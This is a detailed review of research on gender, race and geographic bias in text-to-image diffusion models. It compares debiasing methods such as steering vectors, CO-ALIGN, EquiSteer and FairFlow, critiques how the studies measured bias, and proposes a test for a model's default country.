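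These probes show that the activations differ, but they don't establish a different mechanism. The word "man" changes the text embedding, which alone can make the activations differ. Images from "a photo of a man" may also show more typical men, or different clothes and backgrounds. A useful control would compare images of men generated from two prompts that don't specify gender, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of somebody". If probes distinguished those equally well, the original result would be weak evidence for a different mechanism.

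The steering results suggest the opposite. With the same layers, strength and starting step, vectors learned from open prompts gave a gender FD of 0.089, and vectors learned from explicit prompts gave 0.087. The open-prompt vectors preserved the original pictures better, with a similarity of 0.883 compared with 0.850. So the two kinds of vector differ, but both change something the model uses to draw gender. The 0.087 in the paper's main comparison appears to come from the explicit prompts, since all the other scores in that row match too.

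Other methods also transfer from prompts that state an attribute to prompts that leave it open. *Balancing Act* (2024) trains a gender classifier on bottleneck activations from 10,000 images generated with the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The classifier can then guide images of doctors and firefighters towards a balanced mix of genders.

The evidence is better that named and unspecified gender differ at the start of generation. Gaintseva and colleagues measured how strongly the cross-attention output pointed along a gender direction. Prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" differed from "a photo of a doctor" on this measure at the first step. A named gender therefore enters through cross-attention immediately, while probes for an unspecified gender become accurate only later. The two cases may begin differently and then lead to the same representation of a man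 or a woman.

### CO-ALIGN and the case for two sources

In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) argue that the bias lies in both the text encoder and the denoiser. Their method, CO-ALIGN, builds a separate graph for each, in which every pair of concepts has a number measuring how closely the model connects them.

For the text encoder, the method measures how close two concepts are by the cosine similarity between their embeddings. By this measure, "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". For the denoiser, the method generates an image of each concept and calculates how much a small change to the weights in each cross-attention head would affect CLIP's match between image and concept. The heads with the largest effects form the concept's fingerprint, and the method compares fingerprints in the same way as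 embeddings.

The denoiser's graph shows a similar gender lean to the encoder's, but this is weak evidence that the denoiser has a separate bias. The denoiser received the encoder's embeddings during the measurement, so a bias in those embeddings could also appear in the fingerprints. CLIP, which scored the images, also has gender associations.

CO-ALIGN then retrains the encoder so that "nurse" is equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse", and adjusts the denoiser to match the new embeddings. In the paper's example, changing only the encoder produced incoherent pictures, and adjusting the denoiser repaired them. This shows that the two parts depend on each other. It doesn't show that the denoiser was biased, because a denoiser with no gender bias could also fail on embeddings it never saw in training.

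The main results cover only the joint edit of the encoder and the denoiser. Comparing the share of women after editing each one alone and after editing both would be more informative.

### What the comparison of debiasing methods shows

The table lists FD scores for CO-ALIGN, Zaleska and colleagues' steering and several earlier methods on the same four occupations in Stable Diffusion. The final column gives the FID for the gender edits, measured against real photographs of faces. Lower is better in every column.

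| Method | Where it acts | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Kwon and colleagues (Asyrp) | Bottleneck | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.1 |
| *Balancing Act* | Bottleneck | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Bottleneck | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 |
| Shi and colleagues (DiffLens) | Bottleneck | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 |
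| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 0.412 | 0.579 | 0.207 | 132.6 |
| Fine-tuning for fairness | Model weights | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| Zaleska and colleagues, steering | Self-attention | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 |
| Mansi and colleagues (CO-ALIGN) | Encoder and cross-attention weights | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 98.9 |

Where a method acts in the network doesn't predict how well it works. Four methods act on the bottleneck, and their gender scores range from 0.046 to 0.408. The ranking also changes with the attribute. UCE has the worst gender score of all the edits but beats DiffLens on race.

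CO-ALIGN's clearest advantage is in race, where its score of 0.043 means the largest group has about 29 percent of the images if the other groups have equal shares. Its lead in gender is less certain. With 500 images per occupation, choosing men and women by coin toss would give an average FD of about 0.025, so the difference between 0.032 and 0.046 could be due to chance. Zaleska and colleagues took their figures for competing methods from Shi and colleagues. Mansi and colleagues give almost identical figures. The table therefore mostly combines separate experiments that used the same prompts.

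### EquiSteer makes cross-attention work

EquiSteer, Gaintseva and colleagues' method, steers every cross-attention layer at every step. Its gender directions come from 126 pairs of prompts that state gender, such as "a man on the street" and "a woman on the street". These prompts put gender into the values that cross-attention passes on, so they provide a clear signal that is missing from images generated with a single prompt that leaves gender unstated.

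To balance gender across images of doctors, EquiSteer first checks whether the prompt already specifies a gender. If it doesn't, the method removes the components of the cross-attention output that lie along the gender directions. It then chooses a gender at random and adds its direction at about the strength found in prompts that specify one.

Gaintseva and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the share of the less common gender.

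| Occupation | Unedited | Li and colleagues' bottleneck vectors | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (women) | 3.0% | 44.5% | 48.3% |
| Doctor (women) | 8.1% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Technician (women) | 0.7% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| Teacher (men) | 22.2% | 8.1% | 42.1% |
| Nurse (men) | 0.7% | 0.4% | 43.2% |

Across all eight occupations, the average distance from an even split fell from 40.3 to 5.1 percentage points, which corresponds to an FD of about 0.07. Steering gender in cross-attention can therefore work about as well as steering it in self-attention, although the two studies used different occupations. Image quality and the match to the prompt hardly changed. The method also lowered the average distance from 38.1 to 7.5 points in Stable Diffusion XL, and from 47.3 to 9.7 in SANA, a transformer that still has separate cross-attention layers.

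Li and colleagues' vectors had almost no effect on images of nurses in this test. EquiSteer may have done better because it also acts on the cross-attention layers after the bottleneck, since those layers can undo a change made at the bottleneck.

Adding a direction without removing the existing signal left an average gap of 16.5 points. Removing that signal first reduced the gap to 9.5 points, and also checking for explicit prompts reduced it to 5.1 points.

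Without the check, the method also changed people whose gender the prompt had specified. Prompts for male workers still produced men in 73 percent of images, and prompts for female workers produced women in 89 percent. If the added vectors had fully controlled gender, both figures would have been near 50 percent. The specified gender must have affected the image partly through information that EquiSteer's directions don't capture.

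Removing the existing signal without adding a chosen gender would reveal more about the default. If the generated doctors were then balanced by gender, the bias toward men must have passed through those directions in cross-attention, though it could still have started in the text encoder.

Methods that change only the text embeddings can also steer gender. In the same comparison, Kim and colleagues' method reduced the average gap from 40.3 to 16.7 points by adding a gender direction to the end marker and the filler tokens after the prompt. For FLUX, *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) changes only the single CLIP vector that summarises the prompt and leaves the second text encoder's output unchanged.

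### FairFlow and particular transformer layers

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that carry gender and race in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They paired prompts that named the same occupation but different attributes, such as a male and a female nurse, and generated both pictures from the same starting noise. During the first 30 percent of generation, they copied one layer's image activations from the second run into the first, then measured how similar the first picture became to the second.

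A few layers had much more effect than the others. In FLUX these were layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, and in Stable Diffusion 3 they were layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. The team inferred from the attention patterns that early layers lay out the picture, middle layers take in the attribute from the text, and late layers spread it across the image. Layer 26 in FLUX showed little attention activity, so its role is less clear.

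Both prompts in this experiment specified a gender, so the experiment traces how an explicit gender reaches the image. Different layers could matter when the gender is unspecified. The similarity measure also covers the whole image, so a layer could score highly by changing the pose or background.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3, where the text representation of "nurse" changes as the image forms. They compared the representations from prompts that left the attribute unspecified with those from prompts that named the stereotypical or the opposite attribute. The neutral representations quickly moved closer to the stereotypical ones. When the team steered only the image activations, the neutral text representations moved towards the opposite ones.

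The picture therefore influences the text. The team describes a loop in which the changed text then strengthens the stereotype in the picture. Their experiment supports the first half of that loop. Testing the second half would require holding the text representations fixed while the image forms and checking whether the skew shrinks.

Steering the selected layers worked best, but steering other layers also had a large effect. The fairness score in the next table runs from 0, when all images show one group, to 1, when the groups appear equally often.

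| Layers steered in Stable Diffusion 3 | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Random layers produced about two thirds of the improvement for both attributes. If the team averaged the gender score over occupations with only six images each, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.69, so the selected layers may have come closer to balance than their score of 0.597 suggests.

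The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of layers. Subtracting one run's activations from the other's gave a gender score of 0.090, no better than without steering. The team had to optimise the vectors to match both the activations and the model's predictions.

### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Zaleska and colleagues' probes find what distinguishes male from female images generated from the same prompt. CO-ALIGN measures associations between concepts in the weights and embeddings, and FairFlow's first experiment follows a named attribute through the layers. EquiSteer tests whether a strong enough signal in cross-attention can override the default.

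EquiSteer's results contradict, at least for gender, the claim by Zaleska and colleagues that self-attention is the most effective place to intervene. Zaleska and colleagues also claim that implicit decisions originate in self-attention, which the probes can't establish. EquiSteer and DiffLens nearly balanced gender without changing the encoder, and kept image quality close to or better than that of the unedited model. These results conflict with the claim by Mansi and colleagues that effective debiasing requires changing both the encoder and the denoiser.

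Much of the bias towards one gender probably comes from the text. Weakening the text's influence made the images more balanced, and so did retraining only the text encoder, as *LightFair* did. If the denoiser amplifies this bias, part of the default is also in its weights. The noise determines which images go against the default, and self-attention helps make each person look consistent.

Swapping activations between images could test the role of self-attention without naming a gender in the prompt. A researcher would take two seeds for "a photo of a doctor", one that gives a man and one that gives a woman, and exchange their self-attention outputs at different denoising steps. If the genders swapped, self-attention would carry the information that determines each image's gender. The researcher could repeat the test with cross-attention to compare the two. To find the source of the default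 itself, the researcher would also have to replace the embedding of "doctor" with a neutral one and count how many women appear over many seeds.

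## Ethnicity and geography as defaults with many values

Most experiments that look for a default inside the model use gender, which researchers usually treat as having two values, so a model that leans away from one must lean towards the other. Ethnicity has more values, and "a house" or "a wedding" could be in any of about 200 countries. Knowing that "a house" is far from "a house in Japan" therefore doesn't identify the country it is close to.

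Averaging activations can also suggest the wrong default. Suppose one number in the activations is 0 for Japanese houses, 5 for French houses and 10 for American houses, and a model draws half its houses as Japanese and half as American. The average is 5, so the model appears to default to French houses, which it never draws. This mistake doesn't arise with two genders, because there is no third value at the midpoint.

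### Three groups and one reference point

To balance race, Zaleska and colleagues trained directions from white to Black, white to Asian and white to Indian. They had no direction for "white", because the model already drew most people as white. When their program picked "white", it left the images unchanged.

An example with three groups shows what this choice does. Place a typical white face at (1, 0, 0), a Black face at (0, 1, 0) and an Asian face at (0, 0, 1), so that each is equally far from the other two. The pairwise directions are:

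- white to Black: (−1, 1, 0)
- white to Asian: (−1, 0, 1)

Both directions have −1 as their first coordinate, meaning "less white". This gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though Black and Asian faces in this example are no more similar to each other than either is to white faces. If the directions started from Asian faces instead, the "white" and "Black" directions would have this similarity.

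Each direction also works properly only on faces from the group it starts from. Adding the white-to-Black direction to an Asian face gives (−1, 1, 1), which is as Asian as before and also Black. EquiSteer avoids this kind of mixture for gender by removing the existing signal before adding a new one.

Leaving "white" images unchanged also affects the final shares. Suppose a model draws 70 percent white, 20 percent Asian and 10 percent Black people, and the program picks each option a third of the time. Even if both directions always work, the final images show 23 percent white, 40 percent Asian and 37 percent Black people, because some of the unchanged images already showed Asian or Black people. In the actual test, the largest group still had about half the images, so other errors had a larger effect.

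An alternative is to give every group its own direction, as *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does by computing a mean direction for each group. But measuring these directions from the average of the model's ordinary images reintroduces the default. With the shares above, that average is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), close to a white face. Weighting the three groups equally moves the reference point to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

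### Who decides what the groups are

Any such calculation needs a list of groups. A list of white, Black, Asian and Indian has no category for someone from Mexico or Iran, so a classifier using it has to assign them to one of the four.

A longer list of ethnic categories doesn't help if the classifier merges the groups. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several models on labelled photographs of faces. LaViDa-Dream classified 84 percent of Southeast Asian faces and 63 percent of Latino faces as East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA, which had the same training pipeline but a different underlying language model, tended to choose Indian or white instead. Two auditors who used these models as classifiers could therefore find different defaults in the same images.

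Human labels vary as well. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports low agreement between annotators and calls ethnicity labels highly subjective. Countries are easier to list, but people within a country may disagree about what represents it. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), the only Swiss German in one group of raters consistently gave lower scores to images that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss.

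Models also associate place with wealth, clothing and setting. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists the details that models exaggerate for particular countries. For people eating in Brazil, these included rainforest, favelas (poor urban settlements) and too many Brazilian flags. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) gives an example of people playing soccer in impractical traditional dress. A direction learned from such images would change wealth and clothing along with nationality.

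### Which places the images resemble

Early evidence comes from finished images. Bianchi and colleagues generated images of household objects with and without a continent named in the prompt, and compared them using CLIP. The images generated without a continent were typically most like the North American ones and least like the African ones, which often showed signs of poverty. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found the same order for kitchens, front doors and beds in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

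Ghosh and Caliskan made a similar comparison for people, using six continents and 27 countries. Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.71 to images of people from Europe and 0.68 to people from North America, but only 0.41 to 0.43 for Africa and Asia. Among countries, the USA was closest at 0.77 and Papua New Guinea furthest at 0.31. The images of Americans were also more varied than those of Papua New Guineans. Variety normally lowers average similarity, so it can't explain why the USA came first. Skin tone could explain much of the USA's lead, since the faces for "a person", Europe and the USA were all light-skinned.

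A prompt that names a continent still doesn't specify a country. For "a person from Oceania", the images were much closer to Australians (up to 0.77) than to Papua New Guineans (at most 0.31). For Africa, they were closest to Ethiopians and furthest from Egyptians. Using "African" as a reference point therefore also brings in the model's default for which Africans it draws.

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) used human ratings instead of CLIP. In the study, 540 participants in 27 countries rated, from 1 to 5, how well images of ten things, including houses, kitchens and weddings, matched their own surroundings. The images came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and half of the prompts named the participant's country.

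| Participants' country | Country not named | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

The gain is a useful measure of a default, because naming a country should make little difference if the model already assumes it. Americans saw almost no improvement. India's high score is more surprising, and generous rating by Indian participants is unlikely to be the main reason for it, since they rated images only 0.25 points above the average when the prompt named their country and 0.85 above it when no country was named. Ratings for images with no country named rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but were unrelated to income per person. The study had too few replies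 from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan to include them, so the result for income might not hold more widely.

In *DIG In* (2023), Hall and colleagues measured how well models draw objects in different regions. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) explains that the regional test uses prompts of the form "{object} in {region}" and compares the generated images with real photographs from six regions. The generated images were often less realistic and less varied for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. Because the prompts name the region, these results don't show which region a model assumes by default.

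The American default persists in newer models. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) generated images of 36 kinds of subject, from houses to chefs, with five models including FLUX.1-schnell and Qwen-Image. The prompts named one of six countries or none. The study clustered the images by their CLIP vectors and compared how each country's images were spread across the clusters. The images with no country specified were most similar to the American ones (0.892), about as similar as China's were to Korea's (0.888). The images with no country specified also looked modern rather than traditional, so the default includes a period as well as a place. India was often close to both the USA and the images with no country, which fits the earlier ratings. But the study included only six countries, so "American" could stand for much of the English-speaking world.

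### Places added by a prompt rewriter

In commercial systems, some of the default geography comes from the language model that rewrites the prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", once in English with no country and again for 31 combinations of language and country. They used a separate model to turn the rewritten prompts into vectors, and measured the cosine distance between each country's version and the version without a country. This distance, which they call markedness, was lowest for the USA in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the UK (0.24 to 0.35), and reached 0.47 for Finland. Language may explain part of the gap, because the prompts for the USA and the UK stayed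 in English while most of the others were translated. It can't explain all of it, because Germany came third, ahead of the English prompts for Australia and India.

The rewriters also used a narrow set of words for some countries. They added terms such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" to Swiss and Nordic prompts regardless of topic. For these countries, 77 to 96 percent of the prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words.

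To test whether this changed the images, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriter, and used a vision-language model to describe the images. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of Australian images only when the prompts had been rewritten, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones for the UK. For India, the image models added bindis and curry even without the rewriter. This is direct evidence that both the rewriter and the image model can add cultural details, although the main experiment covered only four countries and one rewriter.

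### Features for culture in the text encoder

There is less evidence from inside the image model. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023) linked the models' leaning towards European languages to how clearly CLIP's text encoder separates letters from different languages. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and changed the encoder's activations.

One study tested two multilingual models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, with prompts in the languages of 15 cultures. Some prompts named both the culture and an object. Others named only the object, so the language was the only clue to the culture. Vision-language models then classified each image by culture. For PEA-Diffusion, they were right 35.6 percent of the time when the prompt named the culture and 21.7 percent when it didn't.

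To find where the encoder handles culture, the team measured how much attention passed between the cultural words and the noun at each layer. The difference peaked at layer 16, so they trained a sparse autoencoder there and looked for features that were often and strongly active for one culture but not for the plain noun. Each of the six cultures they plotted had one or a few such features, at different positions.

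| Change to PEA-Diffusion | Prompt | Culture identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Names the culture | 35.6% |
| Culture features switched off | Names the culture | 7.7% |
| Random features switched off | Names the culture | 33.0% |
| None | Names only the object | 21.7% |
| Culture features strengthened | Names only the object | 33.9% |
| Random features strengthened | Names only the object | 21.0% |

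Random guessing among 15 cultures would be right about 7 percent of the time, so switching off the features removed nearly all the recognisable culture. The random features are a weaker control than they seem, because many may already have been inactive. Equally active features would have made a better comparison.

The team concludes that the model contains information about these cultures but fails to use it when the prompt names only an object. The improvement from strengthening the features supports this, but doesn't show which culture the model defaults to. The test has no category for the USA or Britain, so it counts both an American-looking house and one with no identifiable origin as wrong.

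*Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) represents cultures as vectors in a model's weights. It examines how similar the cultures are and how their representations differ between blocks of the network. Simply merging the vectors for several cultures made them interfere with each other, so a model may not store each culture as an independent attribute that one can add or remove.

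### Ranking hairstyles by race

The bottleneck comparison by Zeng and colleagues, described earlier for gender, also works with more than two groups. For each description i and group j, it takes the cosine distance d_ij and subtracts the description's mean distance to all n groups:

d′_ij = d_ij − (1/n) Σ_k d_ik

A negative score means the description is closer to that group than to the groups on average. The next table shows the calculation for one description, "a person with a curly afro". The groups and distances are invented, but chosen to give the published score for "African".

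| Group | Distance | Distance minus the mean of 0.631 |
|---|---|---|
| African | 0.400 | −0.231 |
| Asian | 0.724 | 0.093 |
| European | 0.740 | 0.109 |
| Indian | 0.660 | 0.029 |

The scores in a row always add up to zero, so they depend on which groups are on the list. Adding a "Caribbean" group at a distance of 0.42 would lower the mean to 0.589 and change the African score to −0.189, without any change to the model. Zeng and colleagues also describe their race scores as the distance to "African" minus the mean for the other groups. With the original numbers, that would give −0.308 but rank the hairstyles in the same order.

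In the ranking, a curly afro was closest to "African" (−0.231), followed by a buzz cut with a clean-shaven face (−0.190) and long dreadlocks (−0.187). Long wavy hair fading from dark brown to blonde was furthest away (0.269). The rankings of the afro and dreadlocks mainly show that the model has learned who usually wears these hairstyles. The buzz cut's ranking is more informative, because people of any ethnicity can have one.

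But the ranking gives only the scores for "African", and a description with a negative score could be even closer to another group. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the model would draw a Black person with a buzz cut by default. Zeng and colleagues checked their gender ranking against generated images, but not their race ranking. When they adjusted the distances by dividing by the standard deviation instead, the rankings were similar. Projecting the vectors onto their principal components often changed the order considerably, except near the two ends, so the top and bottom of the list are more trustworthy than the middle.

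### Soups on a map

Zeng and colleagues also collected bottleneck vectors for 24,700 food captions and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. When they kept only certain kinds of soup, Asian soups tended to appear towards the top and Western soups towards the bottom. They treat this as a hint that the model represents culture.

The separation of the soups on the map is weak evidence for a representation of Asia or the West. The map uses t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points together but can distort the distances between distant groups, and the map's vertical direction has no fixed meaning. The captions also describe the food, so noodles or cream alone could separate the soups. In the full map, square and rectangular plates formed separate clusters, which suggests that presentation strongly affects these vectors.

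Like the group of wedding captions, the map can't show a default. To find one, someone would have to compare "a bowl of soup" with "a bowl of Chinese soup", "a bowl of French soup" and many others, using the captions' original vectors instead of their positions on the map.

### A direct test with country names

Internal evidence is thinner for geography than for gender, because researchers have mostly compared finished images, or traced and strengthened a culture that somebody specified. A test closer to the one for gender in ten professions could use "a house" and "a wedding":

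1. Write versions of each prompt for at least 30 countries, with several from every region.
2. Run all the versions from the same noise, and save the activations at the bottleneck or, in a transformer, at a chosen block.
3. For each seed, record which country's version is closest to the prompt without a country.
4. Generate images from the prompt without a country, and ask people from the listed countries which places they resemble.
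5. Compare the two sets of shares.

Recording the closest country for each seed avoids averaging, which could make a mix of Japanese and American houses look French. Human judges are necessary because CLIP is unreliable for this task. When Basu, Babu and Pruthi had CLIP choose which of two images better represented a country, its choices matched people's 52.4 percent of the time, barely above chance.

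The marked prompts could also distort the result. If "a wedding in Brazil" produces flags and favelas, "a wedding" will be far from it even if the model's default wedding would look ordinary in São Paulo. The USA might then appear closest to the default partly because the model exaggerates it least. Real photographs would give a fairer reference. A researcher could add noise to photographs of houses from each country and save the activations while the model denoises them, much as *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* did with paintings.

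Testing a single prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 31 versions and 60 seeds, would take about 34 minutes, compared with three minutes to generate 60 images of houses. The extra time would be worthwhile if researchers could predict defaults from the activations without people having to judge every new set of images. To find out, a researcher could finalize the method using houses and weddings, use it to predict the mix of countries for "a kitchen", and only then generate the kitchens.
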